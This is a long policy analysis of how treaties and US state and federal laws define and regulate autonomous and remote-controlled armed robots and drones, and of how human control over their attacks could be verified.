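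| Machine | CCW experts | US directive | Massachusetts | New York City | Federal drone ban | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-type drone with a remote crew | No: the crew selects each target | No: the crew selects each target | Yes: it flies at a distance and carries missiles | Yes: people operate it remotely | Yes: it is an unmanned aircraft with missiles | Yes: an absent crew fires the missiles |
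| First-person-view drone with terminal guidance | No: the pilot picked the specific target | No: it is semi-autonomous | Yes: it acts on commands, then on sensor data | Yes: a person and then a computer operate it | Yes: it is an unmanned aircraft with an explosive | Yes: an absent pilot controls the explosive |
| Remote-fired sentry gun | No: a person selects and fires | No: a person selects and fires | Unclear: it swivels but cannot travel | Yes: it senses and has a remote operator | No: it does not fly | Yes: an absent person fires it |
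| Radio-controlled robot dog with a rifle | No: software only keeps it walking | No: its operator chooses what to shoot | Yes: it walks at a distance on commands | Yes: it has a weapon and a remote operator | No: it does not fly | Yes, unless its handler counts as present |
| Loitering munition that picks its target | Yes: it chooses within a category | Yes: it selects and attacks alone | Yes: it flies in response to sensor data | Yes: a computer operates it | Probably, if it counts as an aircraft | Probably not: nobody controls it after launch |
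| Police bomb robot | No: an officer operates it | No: an officer operates it | Probably not: a disrupter is for bombs, not people | Only if its use is likely to kill or badly injure | No: it does not fly | Unclear: a disrupter fires a shot but is a tool |
| Landmine | No: it reacts but does not choose | No: the directive excludes mines | No: it cannot move | Probably not: a simple mine has no computer | No: it does not fly | No, unless someone sets it off remotely |

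The CCW and Pentagon definitions cover only the loitering munition. That suits a law against weapons that kill without a human decision, but it wouldn't help a legislator who wanted to stop people from putting rifles on robot dogs. Connecticut's wording covers the four machines that a person uses to attack from a distance, but probably not the loitering munition, which selects its own target.

Most delegations in Geneva leave landmines out of the definition of an autonomous weapon, even though a mine can kill anyone who steps on it with nobody watching. Sari explains that selecting a target means choosing between alternatives, and a mine only reacts to weight or contact. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, does select targets, because it searches an area for radar signals and compares them with a library of hostile ones. A more practical reason for leaving mines out is that another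 part of the CCW already regulates them. These reasons may not satisfy someone whose concern is that no person judges each killing.

Whether the definition covers a sentry gun depends on the word "movement". Courts often assume that every word in a list adds something. On that assumption, "movement" must mean more than "locomotion", and a gun that turns on its post would qualify. But courts also interpret a word by the words around it, and "locomotion", "navigation" and "flight" all involve going somewhere. A drafter could settle the question by adding "whether fixed or mobile".

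### Less-lethal weapons

A robot with a stun gun or tear gas counts as a weapon under Massachusetts bill H.5444 but usually not under the New York City bill. H.5444 includes any device designed to "threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury", and it lists chemical irritants and kinetic impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets. The New York bill covers only devices designed to cause death or serious physical injury. Wood criticised this narrower definition because it stops short of banning the use of force by robots.

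The two definitions that cover autonomous weapons differ here as well. The Geneva definition covers only systems capable of killing, although In den Bosch's explanation implies that such a system still counts when it destroys an empty truck. The American directive also applies to non-lethal force (CNAS 2023, an annotated copy of the directive from the Center for a New American Security).

Including less-lethal weapons in the definition prevents arguments about how dangerous a particular device is. Rubber bullets sometimes blind or kill people, and a mount that holds a tear gas launcher may also hold a gun. But including them also takes away a tool that police might have used instead of live ammunition. North Dakota allowed police to put tear gas or rubber bullets on a drone, but not lethal weapons, according to *The Problem With Banning “Weaponized” Drones* (McNabb, 2017). Including less-lethal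 weapons makes sense for a drafter who fears that robots will intimidate crowds. If the aim is only to prevent killing, leaving them out makes the law narrower and gives it fewer opponents.

### Capability, use and possession

In den Bosch said that the CCW description depends on what a system can do, and that the experts had not adopted proposals to base it on the system's design purpose or primary function. An army therefore cannot exempt a weapon by promising never to switch on a feature. Inspectors could also examine a weapon before anyone used it, at least if its owner let them see the software.

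However, the description also excludes systems when people have determined the specific target, and this depends on how they use the weapon. Suppose a crew sets a drone to attack "military trucks" on Monday, then marks one particular truck for it on Tuesday. The drone is an autonomous weapon on both days if judged by capability, but only on Monday under the exclusion. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability favours counting it on both days. A government that owned thousands of these drones would have a strong reason to argue against this.

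A definition can also become much broader when it includes what components are capable of doing. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts with a real connection to the working of the weapon. The final text replaced this with "operating together". EJIL: Talk! points out that a weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it, and a third machine may attack, and these roles may change from hour to hour. Sensors that are merely capable of contributing might then count as parts of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. In den Bosch maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones and avoid a term that delegations understood in different ways. The negotiators may have intended that, but a lawyer who has only the text could easily conclude otherwise.

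Drafters of laws for civilians usually choose between banning possession and banning use. The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, makes it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate an armed robotic device. The federal ban covers only operating one. If police found a drone armed with a pistol in somebody's garage, they could charge the owner under the Massachusetts bill for possessing it. Under the federal rule, they would have to show that he had flown it, and he would face a civil penalty of at most $25,000.

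A possession ban lets police act before anyone is hurt, which existing criminal law often does not allow. It also criminalizes people who never meant to fire anything, so it needs more exceptions and a more careful definition of "weapon".

### Laws that cover too much

The federal ban defines "weapon" loosely. Some farm pesticides are substances readily capable of killing a person, so a court that took the definition literally could apply the ban to a crop-spraying drone. Rupprecht Law lists other useful drones that the ban affects, including ones that drop explosives to set off avalanches or start controlled burns. The breadth is tolerable because operators can apply to the FAA for authorisation, although they have to wait for it.

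McNabb raised similar objections to a later Connecticut proposal. Hobbyists build armed drones that fight each other inside netted arenas, and power companies in China have used flamethrower drones to burn rubbish off their lines. She doubted that legislators had ever seen a drone battle, and suggested they ask whether they needed a special law at all to prevent violence.

H.5444 solves most of these problems with the words "to a person". A sprayer is designed for crops and a battle drone's saw for other drones, so neither is designed to injure a person. But the definition misses devices that weren't designed as weapons but are used as them, such as an ordinary drone that drops a can of petrol on a crowd. A better definition would cover devices "designed or used" to injure people, which would keep the sprayer legal unless someone used it to hurt people.

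The word "threaten" in the same definition causes trouble for film-makers. A replica rifle on a robot cannot hurt anyone, but it may well be designed to threaten, and a blank-firing gun is a firearm in any case. The bill allows the attorney general to grant waivers for entertainment and education. A film crew that did not know it needed a waiver would face at least 18 months in prison if a court found it had acted knowingly.

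H.5444 also covers guided missiles, because they are devices that fly at a distance from their operators on commands or sensor data. The bill exempts the military, and defence companies working within the scope of a Defense Department contract. Raytheon, a large maker of missiles and air defences, has plants in Massachusetts. A company there would need a waiver from the attorney general to build a missile for direct sale to a foreign government. The drafters probably did not intend to give the attorney general that power.

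Geneva negotiators excluded most missiles through the rule on specific targets, but some are borderline. According to CNAS (2021), the US Army's ATACMS missile was meant to carry six smaller munitions, each able to search for and attack an armoured vehicle. People choose the group of vehicles but not which vehicle each munition hits. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it hunted for the tanks one by one. A time limit and a boundary on the map would make "specific group" much easier to apply.

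### Laws that a software update escapes

A drone with terminal guidance needs only a program that finds targets such as trucks without human help to become an autonomous weapon. An army could store 10,000 of these drones without the program, which would keep them outside the CCW description, and install it when a war began. A definition of capability based only on the software currently installed would therefore do little to limit arsenals.

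If "capable" also includes whatever a machine could do after an update, the definition becomes too broad. It would cover nearly every modern attack drone, and perhaps a hobby camera drone with a grenade attached. American law on machine guns offers a middle way, because it treats a part designed solely for converting an ordinary gun into a machine gun as a machine gun itself. A law on autonomous weapons could treat target-selecting software for armed drones the same way, so that an army or a company would break the law by stockpiling the program, even before installing it. But programs are much easier to copy and hide than metal parts, and the same code may have innocent uses.

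Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at the Geneva talks wanted new training and technical support whenever developers changed an AI system. They also disliked a clause that bars a weapon from "significantly" modifying its own mission parameters without human involvement, because the word permits smaller changes. Nobody has defined how many smaller changes would together count as significant.

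An army can also stay outside the definition by giving a person a very small role. Suppose that software in a headquarters examines thousands of images and recommends targets, and an officer approves each one with a tap before a remote crew attacks. No machine has engaged a target without human intervention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier version of the CCW text would not cover such decision-support systems, and the final version still covers only systems that engage targets themselves. Defining the machine does not settle whether the officer's tap amounts to control.

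In den Bosch told the treaty's members a week after the adoption that the description was meant to "withstand the test of time", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The description names no particular technology, which should help. The Massachusetts definition may age better still because it covers both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. The main drafting advantage of covering both is that a remote-controlled drone remains just as illegal after a software update makes it autonomous.

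### A wrong number in the police clause

Even a good definition can fail because of an error elsewhere in the bill. In the version of H.5444 that a House committee released on May 19, 2026, subsection (e) lets police possess and operate armed robots for three purposes:

- Clause (i) covers destroying or defusing explosives.
- Clause (ii) covers destroying property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
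- Clause (iii) covers testing, education and training for the uses "permitted by clauses (ii) and (iii)".

The last clause refers to itself and omits clause (i). The drafters almost certainly meant "(i) and (ii)". Taken literally, the clause lets officers train to blow a door open but not to defuse a bomb, even though police have mostly used these robots for bomb disposal.

A judge would probably correct such an obvious mistake, and few prosecutors would charge a bomb squad for practising. But because the bill carries a mandatory prison term, a cautious police lawyer might still tell the squad to stop training with live charges until the legislature had fixed it. Changing two numerals would repair clause (iii). Writing "the uses described in this subsection" would have avoided the error, because those words stay correct when somebody adds or deletes a clause. The same subsection permits robots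 with "disrupter technology", a term the bill never defines.

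## Checking that a person is in control

A law that permits teleoperated weapons and forbids autonomous ones works only if somebody can tell which kind carried out an attack. This is hard partly because a person can approve each target while knowing almost nothing about it. It is also hard to prove that a person chose the target, and outsiders may have only the army's word for it.

### What the operator can see

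Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggested some tests of human control for remote-controlled tanks in an interview with the online magazine Inverse (2016). He asked how much information the person choosing the targets has, how many tanks she supervises, how well she understands a situation from far away, and how easily a software update could make the tank autonomous.

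Two physicists from the same committee, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), had already proposed stricter rules in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They noted that the Pentagon's directive relies on an operator "selecting" the target but doesn't explain what she has to do. Selecting could mean moving a cursor over a truck, or just saying "Go" when the software shows her only one candidate. They wanted two unmistakable actions, one to select the target and another to attack it. They also wanted the commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the software's assessment, and to hold fire if he could not. Few modern headquarters could meet this requirement, because their software sorts through more images than their staff could look at.

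Terminal guidance makes it harder to pass Asaro's first test. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), the distance at which Ukrainian drones could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in good conditions. Suppose a drone's camera has a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. A six-metre truck would be about 20 pixels wide from 200 metres away, but only four from one kilometre and two from two kilometres. A zoom lens would help, but at 100 kilometres an hour the drone still takes 36 seconds to fly the last kilometre. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can't call off the attack when someone walks up to the truck during that time.

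An operator can choose every target and still lose some control each time the software improves. A drafter could address this by limiting the time or distance between the operator's decision and the impact.

### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because crews relied on automated settings that had misidentified the aircraft. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting software that is more reliable than one's own judgment. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

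*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten more in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested, and whether it was right.

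People with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most readily. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that this group changed their answers in 25% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 20% for participants with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

These figures include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they do not directly measure excessive trust. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they did little better than guessing in the practice rounds. They got an average of 2.65 out of five right, and guessing would have given 2.5.

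A later study is more useful to a lawmaker because it tested future officers and counted mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also gone to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

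The trained cadets did better than the civilians, but even they gave in to about one piece of wrong advice in twelve. Hearing that the adviser had been tested extensively made the cadets change their answers nearly twice as often, but made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered for the study, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

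This test was easier than war in at least one way, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas targeting software usually shows its recommendation first. An army could copy the experiment by making operators record what they think an object is before they see the software's answer.

Human checks may be weakest on the software that armies trust most. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more errors when a system is nearly always right than when its accuracy varies. Airport security has a similar problem, and some airports insert fake images of weapons into the scanner's display to see whether staff notice. A law could require armies to test their operators with false targets in the same way and to report how many the operators catch.

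### Several machines for each operator

How many drones one person can handle depends on how much attention each needs. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes, one operator can in theory run six. But two drones may each find a target at the same moment, and the operator must then either delay one decision or make both in a hurry.

In a 2007 experiment, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and understood less of the situation. The researchers noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11. The missiles flew themselves, so a person could handle far fewer drones that need steering.

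Armies want each pilot to control more drones because pilots are scarce. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in Russia's arms industry told the news agency TASS that Russian forces had tested, in combat, AI that lets one operator control several first-person-view drones. The operator switches between drones while the others cruise on their own. She could still have real control if she flies each final approach herself. A legal limit would therefore do more good if it capped how many attacks one person may direct at once rather than how many machines she supervises.

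### Approvals that take seconds

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who had used Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

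The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues also call the original reports' claim about seconds "likely incorrect" and write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They rely on a *Washington Post* investigation for this rather than their own research. Horowitz had helped to write the Pentagon's 2023 directive while in government, so he is not neutral. If their explanation is right, though, a rule about how long operators must look at each target would not solve the problem, because a careful analyst who follows a lax standard will still approve bad targets.

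American forces have also sped up targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an army corps using the Maven Smart System, which finds likely targets in images and other data, did with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Neither figure measures how long a commander thought about each target. Most of the time saved may have come from faster searching and paperwork, so the speed isn't evidence of careless approval.

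Engineers don't yet have an agreed way to build meaningful human control into a weapon. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, calls such control a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It proposes testing override and abort controls with real operators in realistic conditions by 2029–2030.

### How jamming pushes armies toward autonomy

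A jammer drowns out the pilot's radio signal with noise. Armies usually put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the noise grows stronger as a drone approaches, while the pilot's signal grows weaker. The link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot would take her final look at the target.

Terminal guidance solves this problem for the attacker. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who told Reuters about hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. In May 2025, Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

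CSIS found that software for a drone's final approach raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that a unit needed one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate. An unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate for manually controlled drones higher, at 30–50% in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If that figure is right, the software roughly doubles the hit rate, and an army would still find that hard to give up.

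It is less clear how many drones have such software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* that Ukraine's forces expected to receive three million first-person-view drones that year. In November, however, Hunder wrote only that Ukraine had dozens of guidance systems and had installed some of them in thousands of drones, which suggests it fell well short of a million.

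The software has spread further since then. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that it reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, when the longer-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front. One of these, the Hornet, can fly more than 200 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months.

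Terminal guidance works only if the link lasts until the operator has picked a target. If jammers cover a whole city, the drone may lose contact long before it reaches the target, and then only software can find it. The adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that two zones of jamming over Kyiv stop Russian Shahed drones that depend on radio or satellite navigation, but that autonomous ones still get through. Some of the autonomous drones may only navigate by themselves toward a fixed location, but nobody can turn any of them back, unlike the drones that the jamming stops.

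Autonomy also appeals to armies because it can make up for a shortage of soldiers and because cheap autonomous weapons are easy to replace, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes.

Cables are the main alternative that keeps a pilot in control. Ukraine delivered 92% as many fibre-optic drones to the front in less than four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. That is nearly three times the 2025 rate. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) even say that fibre-optic drones made the contest between jammers and radio links obsolete. But a cable reaches a few tens of kilometres at most, so it can't replace the radio link on a drone like the Hornet.

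Kostiuk and colleagues also found that operators still make the lethal decisions, but this is hard to confirm with the Hornet drone. Axe describes the software on drones of this type as terminal guidance for when the operator loses contact, while Rozouvan mentions "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", and the drone would look the same with either.

### The same drone with different software

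Arms inspectors usually rely on things they can count or measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors could tell permitted missiles from banned ones by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Nothing comparable exists for AI. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary by a supporter of a ban, concedes that the difference between an autonomous weapon and one under human control may be just "a few lines of code or a switch".

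Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack by itself. Inspectors could try to read the software, but he thinks armies would find this far too intrusive. Even if armies allowed it, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has a system for checking compliance. But those weapons are easier to recognise than autonomous ones. A doctor can identify an injury from a blinding laser, but a wound from an autonomous drone looks the same as one from a piloted drone.

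### Sealing a record of each attack

Since inspectors can't rule out autonomy beforehand, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. Their method would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes that identify her and her commander. Her army keeps this record.
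2. A computer calculates a "hash" of the record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, but nobody can work out the contents from it.
3. A "glass box", a device with hardware and software that inspectors can examine, stores the hash and the time.
4. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired. The operator's command must come before the shot, and the code's arrival proves that the two were in contact.
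5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes. Months later they ask for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. If a record produces the same hash, nobody has changed it since the attack.

The delay protects military secrets, and a thief who stole the codes would learn nothing useful. Altmann adds that armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be small. Ukraine's practice supports him. Its defence ministry said drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025 and that video confirmed every one, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026).

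Inspectors could watch a random sample of the videos instead of all of them. If no person had made the decision in 1% of the recorded attacks, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those attacks (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The records would also show how long each operator looked before she approved an attack, which is what the Israeli army and its critics disagree about.

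But a random sample would only catch violations that the army had recorded, and an army that launched an illegal autonomous attack would probably leave it off the list. Inspectors would therefore also have to demand the records of attacks they knew about from wreckage or witnesses. The army couldn't write a convincing record later, because its hash would not match any that the inspectors already held. It could still stage a false record at the time of the attack by having an operator press buttons that did nothing. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

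A more basic problem is that jamming can keep the record from reaching the control station. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the station just before the attack. With terminal guidance, the link may already have failed by then. A lawful attack on a truck that a person had marked would leave the same gap in the record as an unlawful one. The army could seal the record when the operator marks the target, while she still has a link. That would prove that she picked a target, but not that the drone hit it. A fibre-optic drone avoids this problem because its link normally lasts until impact.

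The original plan also doesn't suit cheap weapons. Gubrud and Altmann wanted every remote-controlled weapon registered and its glass box inspected periodically, which is reasonable for a few hundred Reapers. But with three million small drones a year, an army would have to register about 8,200 a day, most of which would soon be destroyed. Inspectors could more easily keep track of the control stations, which survive the attack.

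### Inspections, wreckage and limits on hardware

Inspectors could look for signs of a secret programme even if they could not read a drone's code. Gubrud and Altmann argue that an effective autonomous weapon needs a lot of testing, and large-scale testing is hard to hide. Their related article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposes routine inspections wherever armies develop, make, store or use nearly autonomous weapons, backed by each country's own intelligence services. Altmann also proposes that states exchange photographs and details of their uncrewed weapons and let foreign observers watch their military exercises. An observer might notice that a force reacted faster than people can, or that a swarm split into more groups than its operators could control.

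This argument is more convincing for large weapons than for small ones. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies training small AI models on small datasets and selling them on compact modules that fit many kinds of drone. A company could do much of this work in an ordinary office and test the results during a war in which thousands of similar drones are already flying.

States may also hesitate to use the inspections a treaty allows. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a country they suspect, but nobody has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

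Investigators can learn more from particular incidents. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations, and would have an independent group follow up suspicious cases, as one already does for landmines and cluster munitions. Missing antennas and readable code revealed that the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia were autonomous, but a government that wanted to hide autonomy would avoid both mistakes. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia copying it, and encryption would also keep investigators from learning how a drone chose its target.

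Limits on hardware are easier to inspect than limits on code. A treaty could require every armed drone to have a radio receiver or a cable. A drone with neither clearly has no pilot, but a drone with a receiver may not be using it. A ban on guidance modules would be more effective, because inspectors could open a drone and look for one. However, it would also outlaw terminal guidance, which can use the same modules. Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring two physical keys to make the weapon work, one held by the operator and one by her commander. Unless someone left both keys in the console, the weapon could not fire with nobody at the controls.

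### Whether a total ban would be easier to check

Most of these difficulties come from allowing one kind of armed drone and forbidding another that looks the same. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be "straightforward to verify", since they have no room for a crew and inspectors could easily recognise them. In 2024 Altmann still thought such a ban would be the best solution for both verification and international security. Inspectors could check for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points for weapons under the wings.

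The claim is right about the use of such weapons. Under a total ban, any genuine video of a drone attacking someone would be evidence of a violation. Nobody would have to establish who or what had chosen the target, so software and sealed records would no longer matter.

A ban on armed drones is much harder to verify for stockpiles. A Predator is visibly built to carry missiles, but a small quadcopter is not. CSIS explains that Ukrainian units turn the same basic drone into a bomber, a flying bomb, a scout or a radio relay by changing what it carries. An inspector who found 10,000 unarmed quadcopters in a warehouse could not tell whether the army meant to use them for reconnaissance or attack. To prevent such stockpiling, the ban would have to limit unarmed military drones as well, and perhaps require armies to keep explosives well away from them. Even then, a government could buy civilian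 drones and arm them once a war began.

Armies would lose far more under a total ban than under a ban on autonomy. About 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, and Altmann concluded that "this train has left the station". Ukraine would have to give up its main weapon while being invaded. By Ukraine's own count, drones accounted for four out of five Russian targets it destroyed or damaged in 2025, and Thomas reported an even higher share of strikes in 2026. Ukraine would have to replace them with artillery and infantry, and Russia has more soldiers. The ban would also outlaw the Russian drones that hit Kyiv, but a government that already attacks cities might not obey it. A country able to make three million drones a year could break the ban and build 250,000 in a month, while an enemy that had obeyed it would have none.

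A less restrictive rule would allow remote-controlled drones but require a working link until impact. The sealed record would cover the whole attack, and any drone that struck without a link would be illegal, whatever its software had done. Armies would have to give up terminal guidance and, based on the CSIS figures, most of their radio-controlled drones would miss when the enemy was jamming them. They could still control drones by cable at short range. The rule would need an exception for homing missiles, and governments would argue over which drones counted as missiles.

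## Banning armed robots in civilian hands

A legislature can ban both remote-controlled and autonomous armed robots in civilian hands because civilians usually lose very little by giving them up, whereas a country that gives up remote-controlled drones might lose a war. Most of the laws passed against remote-operated weapons apply to civilians. Forty American states had banned hunting over the internet by 2008, at least seven ban armed drones, and Congress has banned armed civilian drones nationwide. Bills that would also cover ground robots have advanced more slowly.

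### Hunting over the internet

In 2005 a Texan named John Lockwood opened Live-Shot.com, a website where customers could hunt from home. He had stocked a fenced pen with animals and set up a rifle and a webcam on a tripod. Customers aimed through the webcam and fired from a computer. Lockwood described the site as a way for disabled people to hunt.

Animal rights groups objected, as did the National Rifle Association and Safari Club International, which more often oppose them. Many hunters follow a principle called fair chase, which requires that an animal have a real chance to escape, and the animals in Lockwood's pen had none. The Humane Society of the United States campaigned for bans, and by August 2008 forty states had passed laws or regulations against remote hunting. Members of Congress introduced a Computer-Assisted Remote Hunting Act in 2005 and again later, but it never passed.

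Live-Shot had closed soon after it opened, and nobody had replaced it. Critics have called the episode a moral panic, and a 2007 article in the *Wall Street Journal* cited the bans as an example of "the gilded life of legislation that nobody opposes". The critics are right that there was no industry to stop. But the bans also burdened almost nobody, because no thriving business had to close and no hobbyist had to give anything up. Nobody can tell whether they deterred anyone, since there may never have been enough customers for a second site.

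The bans were narrow, which helped them pass but makes them a poor model for a broader law. California's forbids shooting an animal with a gun "accessed via an Internet connection". If Lockwood had controlled the rifle by radio from a cabin beside the pen, that ban would not have applied, though other hunting rules might have. A hunting ban also doesn't stop the owner from keeping the rifle on its motorised tripod or firing it at something other than an animal. A law meant to protect people has to ban the armed device itself, or its use against them, whatever kind of link controls it.

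### Guns and flamethrowers on drones

In July 2015 a Connecticut teenager posted a video of a homemade drone firing a handgun as it hovered. That December he posted another, of a drone roasting a turkey with a flamethrower. Local police said they had found no law that he had broken with the gun drone. The Federal Aviation Administration investigated him and his father, and a long court case followed, according to DRONELIFE (2017).

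Connecticut's bills failed, but other states had bans. In 2017 DRONELIFE listed Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. North Carolina and Wisconsin had passed their laws in 2014, before the videos appeared. Rupprecht Law also lists Florida, and Utah passed a ban in 2017. That makes at least seven states, and possibly more, because legislatures often change their drone laws.

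The laws punish different acts. A man who bolts a pistol to a drone but never flies it has broken the law in North Carolina, which bans possessing an armed drone, and in Vermont and Nevada, which ban arming one, but not in Wisconsin, which bans only operating one. Nevada punishes firing the weapon more severely than arming the drone.

Federal law controls the airspace, but in December 2015 the FAA told the states that a ban on attaching firearms to drones was within their ordinary police powers. The states could therefore act before Congress did and keep their own penalties afterwards.

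The federal ban on armed civilian drones became law on October 5, 2018, as section 363 of that year's FAA Reauthorization Act. In August 2019, the FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* warned people not to copy videos they had seen of drones carrying guns, bombs, fireworks or flamethrowers.

The penalty of up to $25,000 is civil, so nobody goes to prison under section 363 alone. This makes the FAA's case easier, because it does not have to prove that the operator meant to hurt anyone, or prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Few people who arm drones to impress an audience would risk that much money for a video, but the fine would hardly deter somebody planning a murder, who already faces life in prison.

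Section 363 also affects people who need armed drones for their work. Rupprecht Law notes that companies developing drone weapons for the government need the FAA's permission to test them in the United States. A drone that carries hazardous material may also need a separate exemption, which the FAA has often granted for crop spraying.

### What Massachusetts would punish

Massachusetts bill H.5444 would ban making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot, whether on the ground or in the air. Under subsection (b) of the version the state House of Representatives passed in May 2026, a first offender would spend two and a half to five years in state prison, or 18 months to two and a half years in a county house of correction. The offender would have to serve at least 18 months before getting parole, work release or time off for good conduct. A second offence would carry five to seven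 years, a third seven to ten, and any later offence ten to fifteen.

The drafters appear to have copied these numbers from the state's law against carrying a gun in public without a licence, which has the same ranges, the same 18-month minimum and the same steps for repeat offenders. But the older law does not apply to guns kept at home, where having an unlicensed gun is a lesser offence with no minimum sentence. H.5444 makes no such distinction, so a man with an armed drone in his garage would face the same minimum as one who took an illegal pistol into a bar, even if he had a licence for the drone's gun.

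Subsection (c) applies to unarmed robots too. It forbids using a robot to threaten a crime, to criminally harass someone, or to physically restrain or try to restrain someone. The maximum for a first offence is two and a half years in jail and a $1,000 fine, with no minimum. Few people would object to the rules on threats and harassment, but the rule on restraint has no exception for medical care, so a hospital could break it by using a robot to hold a confused patient in a chair.

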